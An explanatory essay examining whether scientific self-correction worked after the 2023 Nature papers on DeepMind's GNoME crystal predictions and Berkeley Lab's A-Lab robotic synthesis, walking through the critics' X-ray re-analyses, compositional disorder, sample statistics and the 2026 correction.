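# Did scientific self-correction work in the AI materials-discovery disputes?

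## The claims of November 2023 and what it would mean to correct them

Scientific self-correction is the process by which a research community finds its errors, settles disputes about them, amends the published record and stops repeating the errors. On 29 November 2023, Nature published online two papers on artificial intelligence and new materials that have become a test case for this process. Google DeepMind's paper described GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system that predicts which crystals could exist. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's paper described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders and interprets the products automatically. Chemists disputed both papers within months, and Nature published a correction of the A-Lab paper in January 2026. Whether this shows that self-correction worked depends on what the papers claimed and how much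 one expects of a correction.

### What the two papers claimed

GNoME is a set of neural networks that estimate the energy of a crystal, the main indicator of whether it would be stable. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained the networks on about 69,000 materials from a public database. They then generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the networks to discard the unpromising ones. They checked the rest with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of proposed structures that the slower calculation confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to above 80 per cent. The process produced 2.2 million structures that appeared stable when compared with those in earlier databases. When the new structures were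 also compared with one another, 381,000 still appeared stable (the publicity rounded this to 380,000).

Nobody made any of these crystals as part of the project. The paper's physical evidence is a comparison with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main register of reported crystal structures, where the team found 736 entries that matched a GNoME structure. Merchant and colleagues listed "synthesizability", whether anyone can make a predicted compound, among the open problems.

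*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the A-Lab paper, reports in its abstract that the laboratory made 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation. For each target, software trained on the published literature proposed up to five recipes. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the powder, a second program proposed new recipes, and the cycle continued until one worked or the recipes ran out. The laboratory tried 355 recipes, of which 37 per cent produced their target. Researchers later reground and reheated some of the failed samples by hand and obtained two more compounds, which is why the total is sometimes given as 43 in later discussions.

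Much of the dispute is about the word "novel". The team began with database entries marked "theoretical", which meant they were not in the ICSD. They then removed any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a text-mined collection of synthesis recipes from more than 24,000 publications, which left 432 candidates. Checking for stability in air cut these to 146, and checking for available ingredients cut them to 58. Szymanski and colleagues wrote that the screening was not exhaustive, and that they had later found literature evidence for a few of the targets. They believed that 52 of the 58 had not been reported before. But they also described all 58 as "new to the lab", meaning that the compounds were not in the training data of the recipe-writing algorithms, which could be true even of a compound that had been in chemistry journals for decades.

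GNoME predicted crystals that might exist, so an error may go unnoticed until someone tries to make one. The A-Lab claimed to have made specific materials, and anyone with the X-ray data can look for errors in that claim. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT interviewed in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), reserves the word "discovery" for a material that someone has conceived, made and validated. By that definition, GNoME discovered nothing by itself, however good its predictions were, and the A-Lab's claim was the stronger of the two.

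### One announcement, two papers

Most readers encountered the two papers together. DeepMind's post of 29 November, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described GNoME's output as "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge" and presented the A-Lab paper as a demonstration of how its predictions could guide automated synthesis. The same day, Berkeley Lab (2023) issued a release on both papers, in which Gerbrand Ceder, the A-Lab's principal investigator, spoke of a "staggering 71% success rate". Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* covered both in one article, as did Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials*, though Axios warned that predicting a material to be stable does not guarantee that anyone can make it.

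GNoME and the A-Lab were only loosely linked. Two GNoME authors, Amil Merchant and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, also signed the A-Lab paper. But the A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures, and GNoME's data were used only to cross-check whether those targets would be stable. Berkeley Lab stated this correctly in a photo caption. The 41 reported successes were therefore not a sample of GNoME's 381,000 predictions, but the headlines could still have led readers to believe that robots had begun to confirm GNoME's crystals.

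Some of the numbers also grew when they were repeated outside the Nature paper. Merchant and Cubuk wrote that outside researchers had independently created 736 of the "new structures" in concurrent work, but according to the paper's methods section, only 184 of the 736 had been discovered since the project began. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s AI has found more new materials in a year* (2023) said that GNoME had predicted 45 times more crystals than had been discovered in the history of science. The multiple seems to come from dividing 2.2 million by 48,000, the number of crystals that earlier work had computed to be stable, but the ICSD alone has about 200,000 entries.

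### The chemistry behind the dispute

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern, and its structure is the arrangement of atoms in the smallest repeating unit. The same atoms can form more than one structure. Pencil lead and diamond are both pure carbon, as Dairaghi points out, and differ only in how their atoms are arranged. In table salt, sodium and chlorine alternate in all three directions, like the colors on a three-dimensional chessboard.

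Computed stability compares a crystal with its rivals. Take a candidate compound AB₂. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and AB₃, so the question is which arrangement has the lower energy. In general:

decomposition energy = energy of the candidate − energy of the best competing mixture of the same atoms

A negative value means the candidate is stable, and a positive value means it would lower its energy by decomposing. The crystals for which no mixture has lower energy form what chemists call the convex hull, and adding a new crystal to the hull can displace an old one. GNoME's additions displaced at least 5,000 crystals that earlier databases had listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expected future work to displace some of theirs.

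Computed stability is only a partial guide to what a chemist can make. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite but lasts indefinitely. The calculations also describe matter at absolute zero and use approximations that fail for some elements. In discussing their failed syntheses, Szymanski and colleagues gave the example of LaMnO₃, which the standard calculation rates as highly unstable although chemists have made it many times. Across their 58 targets, they saw no clear relation between decomposition energy and whether the synthesis worked, but they had chosen all 58 for being stable or nearly so, which left little variation in which a relation could appear.

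Both papers rely on two databases. The ICSD mostly records crystals that chemists have found, while the Materials Project, which Berkeley Lab founded in 2011, holds calculations for both known and hypothetical crystals. Table salt is in both databases, but CaFe₂P₂O₉, one of the A-Lab's targets, was in the Materials Project and not the ICSD. The team used this kind of absence from the ICSD as its first sign that a material was new.

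Chemists usually use powder X-ray diffraction (XRD) to find out what is in a powder. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between their layers of atoms, so a scan across the angles gives a row of peaks. Potassium chloride has the same structure as table salt but larger metal atoms, and its peaks sit at slightly smaller angles. A powder containing both salts shows both sets of peaks. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* likens the method to working out an object's shape from its shadow on a wall. The comparison is good because different objects can cast the same shadow. Similarly, an unfamiliar row of peaks may come from a new compound or from a mixture of two known ones.

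Chemists usually choose between such explanations by Rietveld refinement. The chemist proposes a list of crystals, calculates the pattern they would produce together, and adjusts the model (the size of the repeating unit, the amount of each crystal, the width of the peaks) until the calculated curve matches the measured one as closely as possible. For a mixture of sodium and potassium chloride, the fit gives the proportion of each. Refinement can only rank the models that someone has thought to try. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, stress that even a close fit does not prove a structure right, and that anyone who reports a new material should first try to explain the pattern with known ones. They also caution that a less symmetrical model has more adjustable numbers, so it needs to fit appreciably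 better before a chemist should prefer it.

The A-Lab automated this work. A neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the likely compounds, and a second program did the refinement. No one had measured patterns for the targets, so the team simulated them from the computed structures. People intervened when the automated fit was poor.

The last concept, compositional disorder, is the least familiar and the most important to what follows. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a solid solution, a single crystal in which the two metals share the same sites at random. With equal amounts of each, every metal site is equally likely to hold sodium or potassium. In an ordered crystal of the same composition, each metal would have its own sites, for instance in alternating layers. XRD measures the average over a disordered crystal, so the pattern looks like that of either pure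 salt with the peaks slightly shifted. Ordering tends to add peaks or change their heights, but if the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons, XRD may not be able to distinguish order from disorder.

This matters because the usual calculations need a definite element on every site. As Leeman and colleagues note, the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the ICSD is missing many that chemists know. Calculations can therefore predict an ordered crystal that seems new when a disordered version is already known, and the claim that it is new then depends entirely on showing that the order is real. Where Szymanski and colleagues suspected disorder, they refitted the pattern with a disordered version of the target and still counted a success if the crystal structure and overall composition stayed the same.

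### How science corrects a published claim

The first check is peer review, in which a journal sends a manuscript to other specialists before deciding whether to publish it. Nature received the A-Lab paper on 16 May 2023 and accepted it on 10 October, after anonymous referees had reviewed it. Referees judge the submitted material and rarely redo the analysis.

Everything after that is post-publication review, meaning criticism and checking by anyone, in any venue. It can start on social media, as it did here when Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the A-Lab's X-ray evidence on X within days. It becomes part of the literature when a journal publishes it, as with the article by Leeman, Palgrave and their co-authors. But a published critique does not change the original paper, so someone who reads only the original may never learn that the critique exists.

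The journal decides whether to change the paper itself. An author correction amends an article that remains published. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* to the A-Lab paper is an example, and it rests on a re-analysis that referees examined after publication. A retraction withdraws the article. People also use the word more loosely, as in the forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, which concerns a manuscript that had apparently not yet passed peer review. Neither a correction nor a retraction changes a press release or a company's blog, so a journal can correct its own record while the claim of "800 years' worth of knowledge" remains in place.

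"Did science correct itself?" is thus several questions, and it helps to keep them apart. The standard used from here on has five stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone finds the error | A specific criticism that others can check |
| Adjudication | The community settles the dispute | Agreement between authors and critics, or a ruling by independent referees |
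| Amendment | The journal changes the published record | A correction or retraction attached to the paper |
| Uptake | Readers learn of the error | Later papers and news reports that use the corrected claim |
| Prevention | Later work avoids the error | New projects that test for known compounds and disorder before claiming novelty |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A journal can amend a paper while authors and critics still disagree about what the robots made. A laboratory can also improve its methods, and so prevent further errors, long before the journal amends the paper. For GNoME, it is not obvious what a journal would amend. The calculations could be sound and the word "materials" too generous, in which case the dispute is over a description, and journals have no settled way of correcting descriptions.

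### Two readings of the episode

People who draw opposite lessons from the disputes mostly agree on what happened. They disagree about what would have happened if the particular chemists who looked had been too busy to do so. The disputes are also poor evidence of how often errors go undetected, since an error that nobody catches produces no dispute to study.

On the optimistic reading, the disputes show the scientific community catching AI overclaims. Experts saw problems early, they could examine them because the A-Lab team had published its diffraction patterns, and the journal eventually changed the paper. This reading would be stronger if several people found the same faults independently, if authors conceded points in response to the evidence, and if later projects used stricter tests. It would be weaker if only one or two people were responsible for finding the faults, or if new papers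 kept making the same mistakes. Hardly anyone argues for this reading at length, and its supporters seem mostly to imply it. In December 2023, VentureBeat treated the affair as showing the value of peer review and transparency, although the criticism it described came from outside and after Nature's referees had approved the paper. Dairaghi observes that "respectful criticism can also inspire improvement", and cites a newer A-Lab procedure that sends ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert. Neither claims that science will reliably catch the errors of AI systems in general.

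On the pessimistic reading, catching the errors depended on few people, happened late and changed the record too little for the process to be relied on. Long gaps between criticism and correction would support this reading, as would claims that stood uncorrected or citations that continued unchanged. Evidence that many other specialists had spotted the same faults, or that the field changed its habits without waiting for the journal, would count against it. This reading has more explicit advocates, but they are mostly talking about science at large. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call self-correction "practically nonexistent in our experience" in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, and in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* (2025) they warn that AI could do science more harm than good without clear protocols for catching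 errors. The forum post on the retracted productivity paper adds that for every case of outright misconduct, many more papers have serious flaws that are hard to detect. These are reasons to expect correction to fail, but they cannot show that it failed here. Anthony Cheetham, a materials chemist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spoke more directly to this case when he told 404 Media, in *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that nobody has enough time in their life to go through 2.2 million possibilities. He was talking about the search for useful compounds, but anyone checking them all for errors would face the same problem.

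## Re-analysis of every compound the A-Lab reported

The A-Lab reported 43 compounds, few enough to check by hand, unlike the 2.2 million predicted crystals. Leeman and colleagues, seven chemists at Princeton University and University College London, examined the X-ray evidence for all 43, including two that the robots had made with human help. In PRX Energy in March 2024, they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. By their count it had made three of its 58 targets, a success rate of 5 per cent, and other researchers had already reported all three.

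The A-Lab team had claimed that the powders contained the target compounds and that those compounds were new. A powder can contain its target even if the target is not new, and much of the evidence in this dispute is relevant to only one of these claims.

### Rebuilding the data from the plots

The critics worked from the plots in the paper's supplementary file because they did not have the A-Lab's raw measurements. Each plot shows the measured pattern as green dots, along with the calculated curve and the difference between the two. Their digitising software did not handle the dots well, so they traced the calculated and difference curves and added them together, which recovers the measured pattern. They then ran Rietveld refinements on the rebuilt patterns in GSAS-II, the same program the A-Lab used.

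Leeman and colleagues published new fits for eleven of the 43 samples, and for 42 they listed known compounds that might explain the diffraction pattern. They declined to go further because they think whoever claims a new material has to prove it.

Leeman and colleagues kept the A-Lab's grading, which classed 36 samples as "successes" because the target made up more than half of the powder, and seven as "partial successes" because it made up less. The 41 compounds in the A-Lab paper's abstract therefore include partial successes. Leeman and colleagues consider even the 50 per cent threshold unusually lenient. Solid-state chemists normally try to make a nearly pure sample before they announce a new compound, partly because impurities make the compound's composition hard to measure.

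### Four kinds of error

Leeman and colleagues sorted the faults into four types and found at least one in 35 of the 36 successes.

| Error | Samples (of 36) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | The calculated pattern is plainly wrong, often missing strong measured peaks |
| Swapped structure | 8 | The team fitted a different structure from the one the Materials Project had predicted |
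| No evidence for ordering | 24 | The prediction gives each element its own sites, but nothing in the data shows that arrangement |
| Already reported | 3 | The identification is right, but the compound was already in the ICSD |

The counts add up to 53 because many samples have more than one fault. The critics' only complaint is the lack of evidence for ordering in 13 samples and the poor fit in seven. They do not call the fit very poor in the other half of the 36, so the dispute over those samples is mostly about what can be concluded from a reasonable match.

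A very poor fit is the most basic failure because it leaves open what the powder contains. The A-Lab's model of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several strong peaks unexplained. The critics could account for all the obvious peaks with four known compounds: two of the starting materials (tin oxide and zirconium oxide), BaSnO₃ at 44 per cent of the weight, and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ at 21 per cent. The last of these has the same composition as the target, but with tin and zirconium sharing sites at random. Even if this disordered version counted as the target, it would make up only about a fifth of the powder, well short of the half that the A-Lab required. In the K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ sample, the unexplained peaks all match chromium oxide, which suggests that at least some of the chromium never entered the target crystal.

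These fits came from a refinement program that Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) trained to minimise the difference between the calculated and measured patterns, as they describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (the A-Lab paper under its corrected title). Leeman and colleagues object that no single measure of that difference can establish that a model is even approximately right. Slightly wrong peak shapes, which an experienced chemist would disregard, can raise the misfit by as much as a peak that the model leaves out, which might mean that the whole model is wrong. Palgrave, one of the two senior critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

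Not all of the errors came from automation. According to the A-Lab paper, people swapped the structures when the automated fit was poor, though Leeman and colleagues write at one point as if the automated refinement had done it. People also chose the database, decided which literature to search and put the word "novel" in the title, so "AI overclaim" describes only part of what went wrong.

The critics accept that the A-Lab made three of the compounds: MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉. They accept the first two somewhat grudgingly, because the fits are poor and the main argument for the identifications is that both compounds are known to exist. CaFe₂P₂O₉ is the only sample with none of the four faults. It was also a showcase for the A-Lab's recipe-improving software. The original route stalled near the end, and the software replaced it with one that left almost ten times as much energy to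 drive the last step, which raised the yield by about 70 per cent. The compound was not in the ICSD, but mineralogists had described it in 2023 as a mineral, crocobelonite.

Other researchers had reported these three only between 2021 and 2023, so a database might understandably have missed them. The critics' figures contain two slips, which don't much affect the conclusion. Their table also marks MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which has been in the literature since 1993, as correctly identified, and that would make four targets and a success rate of 7 per cent. They also compare their 5 per cent with a claimed 78 per cent for 43 compounds out of 58, but 43 out of 58 is 74 per cent. The higher figure appears to leave out three targets whose computed stability the A-Lab team had come to doubt.

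### Mg₃NiO₄: the right ingredients in a different crystal

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, is the easiest case to follow in detail. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they form solid solutions in any proportion, which chemists have long studied as catalysts. The Materials Project instead predicted a crystal with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, in which each metal has its own sites. Apart from the oxygen, layers containing both metals would alternate with layers containing only magnesium.

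That alternation would add a peak to the X-ray pattern at about 21.1 degrees. In a random mixture, neighboring layers are on average identical, and the waves they scatter at that angle cancel out. In the ordered crystal the layers differ, so the cancellation is incomplete. Nickel has more than twice as many electrons as magnesium, which should make the peak easy to see, but the measured pattern does not have it.

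The size of the repeating unit then gives the composition. In the A-Lab's own structure file, its edge is 4.20311 Å long (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The edge is 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 Å in pure nickel oxide. According to Vegard's law, a rule of thumb that usually works well, the edge of a solid solution changes in proportion to its composition:

nickel share = (4.214 − 4.20311) ÷ (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.01089 ÷ 0.0422 ≈ 0.26

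About 26 per cent of the metal atoms should therefore be nickel, compared with 25 per cent in the formula Mg₃NiO₄. This agreement is about as good as one could hope for, because the two oxides differ by only 0.04 Å and an error of 0.001 Å would shift the answer by more than two percentage points.

So the ingredients combined in the intended proportions, but they formed a member of a well-known series of solid solutions. The peak's absence is visible in the published plot and the edge length comes from the A-Lab's file, so neither step of this argument depends on the critics' digitised data. The A-Lab's file describes a disordered crystal, but the team reported the ordered one, so Mg₃NiO₄ counts as a swapped structure as well as a case of unproven ordering.

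The two teams largely agree about what was in this powder. The A-Lab counted a disordered version of a target as a success, so it counted Mg₃NiO₄. Leeman and colleagues reject that rule because ordered and disordered versions of a compound can differ in their magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a prediction about one does not apply to the other. The rule is a defensible measure of whether a recipe worked, but it cannot support a claim of novelty, because only the ordering distinguished the target from a known material. Leeman and colleagues add that a different route may still produce the ordered crystal.

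Two other samples are similar. The predicted form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the partial successes, should have a very strong peak at 17.9 degrees. The measured pattern instead matches a disordered version with exactly the same composition, which another group reported in 2003. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering would raise a peak near 18.4 degrees from 33 to 59 per cent of the strongest peak's height, and the A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimates the measured peak.

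### Where X-rays can hardly tell the difference

The evidence against the five lead-antimony compounds is weaker. They are pyrochlores, crystals with two kinds of metal site. Lead occupies one kind, and antimony shares the other with iron, indium, hafnium, tin or zirconium. The Materials Project predicted that antimony and the metal sharing its sites would be arranged in an ordered pattern. But the ICSD already contained a disordered version of each compound. Leeman and colleagues trace these versions to papers from 1985 and 1986 by Cascales and coworkers, who described the arrangement as random.

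For the tin compound, the calculated patterns of the ordered and random versions are almost identical. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so swapping them changes the pattern very little, and the extra peaks that ordering should produce are very weak. Indium, with 49 electrons, poses the same problem. Leeman and colleagues also put hafnium in this group, which looks like a mistake, since it has 72. The size of the repeating unit does little to distinguish the two versions either, because the A-Lab's figures differ from those for the known disordered compounds by 0.05 Å for tin and by less than 0.03 Å for the other four.

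Leeman and colleagues refitted all five patterns with the known disordered compounds. The tin sample, for example, fits well as the pyrochlore from the 1980s plus some tin oxide. A perfectly ordered powder would have given nearly the same pattern, so the fit does not show that the atoms were disordered. They rely on Occam's razor, which favors the known compounds, and that seems enough to defeat the claim of novelty. To call the tin compound new, the A-Lab team needed evidence that it differed from the one in the ICSD, which their method could hardly have provided.

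The pigment Naples yellow belongs to the same chemical family. Leeman and colleagues write that the ancient Egyptians used versions of it, some containing tin, and that it has been lost and rediscovered several times since, "most recently by A-lab".

A better experiment might have helped determine whether one sample, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, was ordered. Ordering would produce a new peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's eight-minute scans started at 10 degrees and would have missed it.

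This problem was common among the predictions because the Materials Project holds only ordered crystals, but there are ways to calculate disordered ones. One old method fills the shared sites with imaginary atoms whose properties lie between those of the real ones, and another calculates every possible arrangement of the atoms in a small block of crystal. The first can be badly wrong, and the second takes a lot of computation as the mixture approaches half and half. As far as Leeman and colleagues know, the Materials Project uses none of these methods.

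Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who did not take part in the re-analysis, also traced the errors to disorder when she spoke to Chemistry World. She said that changing the composition of a molecular compound changes its crystal structure completely and obviously, whereas in an inorganic solid one element can replace another at random without changing the structure. Many of the A-Lab's products therefore had identical X-ray patterns, but the system treated each new composition as a new compound. She thinks a knowledgeable human will have to check such results until AI systems can handle crystal sites that different elements share.

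Her comment is useful because she had no stake in either paper and was not hostile to the project, which she called "worthy of high-level publication". But it is a chemist's judgment given to a journalist, not a second re-analysis. She also blames the AI for the mistake, although the A-Lab team had drawn up the list of supposedly new compounds before the robots started work. Better software for reading X-ray patterns could have revealed that a product was disordered, but it would not have stopped the team from choosing a target already known in a disordered form.

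### Ceder's reply

In December 2023, before the full re-analysis existed, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn to the criticisms Palgrave had posted on X. He presented additional data and argued that they confirmed the syntheses. VentureBeat described the data as evidence that the A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients. Ceder granted that a human could refine the patterns better, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, not what a person can do afterwards with its samples.

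Data on composition could answer some of the doubts. For example, the predicted X-ray pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost the same as that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, a known compound that contains no calcium, so X-rays alone cannot show whether any calcium entered the crystal. Finding calcium and nickel together in individual grains would be evidence that it did. An average over the whole powder would be much weaker evidence, because the A-Lab started with weighed ingredients, and unless some of them evaporated, the average composition would be about right even if nothing had reacted. Leeman and colleagues also point out that in a mixture such an average may not represent the compound of interest.

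Measuring composition cannot rule out the most common error, which is mistaking a disordered compound for an ordered one. Ordered and disordered Mg₃NiO₄ contain the same elements in the same proportions, so both sides would expect the same measured composition. Composition also doesn't show whether someone had already reported a compound.

Ceder's statement of the aim is a fair response to the complaint that the fits were crude only if those fits were good enough to identify the products, because the A-Lab's achievement was measured by the number of correct identifications. Ceder's group also claims that the system offers a quick way to prove that a substance can be made before human chemists take over. Leeman and colleagues reply, on the same grounds, that the A-Lab paper does not provide that proof. They also reject the explanation that the compounds were "new to the A-Lab", because the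 paper's title and abstract referred to novel materials without that qualification.

### How much the critique can establish

Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that the digitised patterns are of lower quality than the originals, and they had to estimate peak shapes without knowing the instrument's settings. They claim only that their fits are better than the published ones, not that they are definitive. A poor fit in the original paper shows that the published analysis gives no good reason to believe the target was there, but it is not evidence that the target was absent. Someone with the original data might get a better fit. The A-Lab team later refitted its original data by hand, and in their 2026 correction Szymanski and colleagues stood by 36 of 40 identifications.

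While Leeman and colleagues were working on their article, Yamamoto and coworkers in Japan independently made Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇ and worked out its structure. They found that its layers were stacked differently from the prediction. They also noted that earlier researchers had mentioned the compound without solving its structure. The result supports the critics without relying on digitised plots, but it covers only one compound.

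The analysis by Leeman and colleagues does not fully support the claim that the A-Lab made nothing new. They say that two thirds of the successes, the 24 samples without evidence for ordering, are likely to be known disordered compounds. They cite a specific earlier report for most of the 24, but none for the three phosphates that combine calcium with cobalt, manganese or nickel. They concede that there is no way to tell from the data whether these three compounds formed. If calcium did enter the crystals, the products may have been new. They also say that Mn₂VPO₇ could plausibly exist as a solid solution of two known compounds, and that such a mixture does not seem to be in the literature. It would be safer to say that the A-Lab paper demonstrated no new material, which is still a serious finding because the paper's title announced novel ones.

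Leeman and colleagues suspected that the problem went beyond the A-Lab. They had looked at a small fraction of GNoME's predictions and noticed similar cases, and they pointed out that the GNoME paper does not mention compositional disorder. But they did not count the similar cases, so their article gives no estimate of how common the problem is among the 381,000.

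## A sample check of the GNoME predictions

Leeman and colleagues could examine every compound the A-Lab reported, but GNoME's list is too long for that, so Anthony Cheetham and his Santa Barbara colleague Ram Seshadri read roughly 260 of its entries. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), published in Chemistry of Materials that April, they reported "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility".

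They call a compound credible if someone could make it with the predicted composition and structure. A novel compound has to be more than a trivial extension of a known one, and a useful one has to show some sign of a function.

### What the critics looked at

Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 of the 2,047 predictions detailed on GNoME Explorer, a section of the Materials Project website, looking for obvious problems. They also drew ten entries at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures. Readers could easily miss how small this random sample was, because Cheetham and Seshadri refer in their introduction to a "small, randomized subset" of both lists, and 404 Media's report gave no number.

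Some of the Explorer entries look chemically absurd. TbSmF₃₀ has thirty fluorine atoms for two metal atoms, far more than the usual rules of valence allow. In the predicted crystal, the surplus atoms form molecules of fluorine gas, and some of these molecules link metal atoms together, which happens in no known fluoride. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that such entries arise because the energy of a gas is hard to calculate.

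TbSmSeO₂ is more typical. GNoME gives terbium and samarium separate sites, although they have the same charge and almost the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 Å). At the temperatures chemists use to make such compounds, the two metals would almost certainly mix across those sites. The mixed compound would have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which appears in a 1960 paper. This mixing is the compositional disorder that caused the A-Lab so much trouble.

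Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, one of the ten random entries, has the same formula as Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists reported in 1967, if its hafnium and niobium are counted as zirconium. Hafnium and zirconium are one of the most similar pairs of elements in the periodic table, and niobium would probably share their sites too. Together the three account for 4 + 1 + 11 = 16 atoms in the formula, with 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, a ratio of 4:2:1.

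The critics found a relative of this kind in the ICSD for all ten. Nine of these relatives had a different symmetry from the prediction, usually a higher one. The exception was Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, which belongs to a well-known family of alloys, and the critics called it "impressive" that the method could find new compositions in that family. In their abstract, they even count new compositions within known structure types as discoveries. They do not score each of the ten entries on each test, so it is not certain that all ten failed, although 404 Media reported that none had passed.

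### What ten entries can show

Suppose that a share *p* of the list would pass the three tests. The chance that *n* random entries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

At 95 per cent confidence, if 300 random entries had all failed, up to about 1 per cent of the 384,870, or roughly 3,800, could still pass. With only ten entries, the upper bound is 26 per cent even if all ten failed, so nearly 100,000 might pass. If Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ counts as a pass, the bound rises to 39 per cent, or about 150,000.

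This calculation requires a random draw. Cheetham and Seshadri say they selected the ten at random but do not explain how, so readers cannot check this, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. The other 250 cannot be used to tighten the bound, because they came from the top of a list that covers about half a per cent of the predictions, and the critics were looking for faults, not scoring each entry. Treating them as a random sample with no passes would give a bound of 1.2 per cent, which the evidence does not justify.

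If all ten entries have a close relative in the ICSD, the same arithmetic implies that at least 74 per cent of the full list probably do too, assuming that the critics would judge the rest in the same way. That is enough to support their complaint that GNoME's output consists largely of variations on known crystals. But a sample of ten could easily miss rare exceptions, so it cannot show that the list contains nothing new. The critics themselves write that they have yet to find a strikingly novel compound but expect that there must be some.

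Two of their findings come from counts of the whole list, not a sample. One is that 18,138 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are also radioactive. Together these entries make up 11 per cent of the list, and few seem likely to pass a test of utility.

The other count concerns symmetry. A crystal has a centre of symmetry if reflecting every atom through one point leaves the crystal unchanged. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common symmetry types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1 per cent of structures. In GNoME's list, the four most common types all lack one, and they account for about 35 per cent. Assigning similar metals to separate sites usually lowers a crystal's symmetry, so one would expect this pattern if artificial ordering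 were widespread. The count cannot identify which entries are wrong, but it covers the whole list and is probably the strongest evidence in the article.

### DeepMind's defence

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the GNoME paper. It said that scientists around the world had already independently made "hundreds" of the predicted materials, and that many predictions deliberately combined known structures with different elements.

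"Hundreds" presumably refers to the 736 matches in the ICSD. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 such matches between GNoME predictions and crystals chemists have made. Four are ruthenium oxides with the formula A₅Ru₂O₁₂, where A is holmium, dysprosium, thulium or lutetium. Chemists thought these compounds worth reporting. They also fit Cheetham's remark to 404 Media that most of the predictions he had seen might be credible but were "simple derivatives" of known things. Each contains only one rare-earth metal, so there is no question of whether two would mix, as there is for TbSmSeO₂.

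A laboratory test had a similar result. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) used a model to pick promising candidates from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria, another database of computed crystals. They made seven of the 16 targets they could analyse. One was Nd₃BTeO₉, a GNoME prediction, which they made nearly pure. They then found that a 2023 paper had already described its synthesis, and that it had the same structure as Bi₃BTeO₉. So GNoME had predicted a compound that exists, but it was neither new nor very different from known compounds. Four of the five researchers work at Altrove, a materials company, but they say openly that most of the compounds they made were not new.

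Merchant and colleagues also offered computational evidence. They recalculated some of the predictions with a more accurate approximation, and 84 per cent of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable, compared with 90 per cent for the Materials Project. Other researchers had added 3,182 compositions to the Materials Project since GNoME's starting data were collected, and GNoME's predictions included 2,202 of them. These checks make it unlikely that the results are an accident of one set of calculations. But the recalculation assumed ordered crystals, so it could not detect disorder, and the Materials Project includes many crystals that nobody has made.

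### Facts and definitions

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Cheetham and Seshadri consider a compound a material only once it shows some utility, so they would call GNoME's output a list of proposed compounds. They also object that the phrase "stable materials known to humanity" leaves out polymers, glasses and composites. Merchant and colleagues were comparing their 421,000 stable crystals, old and new, with the 48,000 that earlier calculations had found, which is an almost ninefold increase. A reader can accept that figure and still object to describing crystals that exist only in a database as "known to humanity".

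Whether the predicted orderings occur in nature is a factual question, and the answer affects the size of the list no matter what its entries are called. If terbium and samarium mix freely, entries that combine them in different ratios may describe points on a single continuous series, and counting each as a separate crystal would then inflate the total. DeepMind's reply about known structures does not address this. The critics concede that the overall compositions are credible and the underlying approach is sound.

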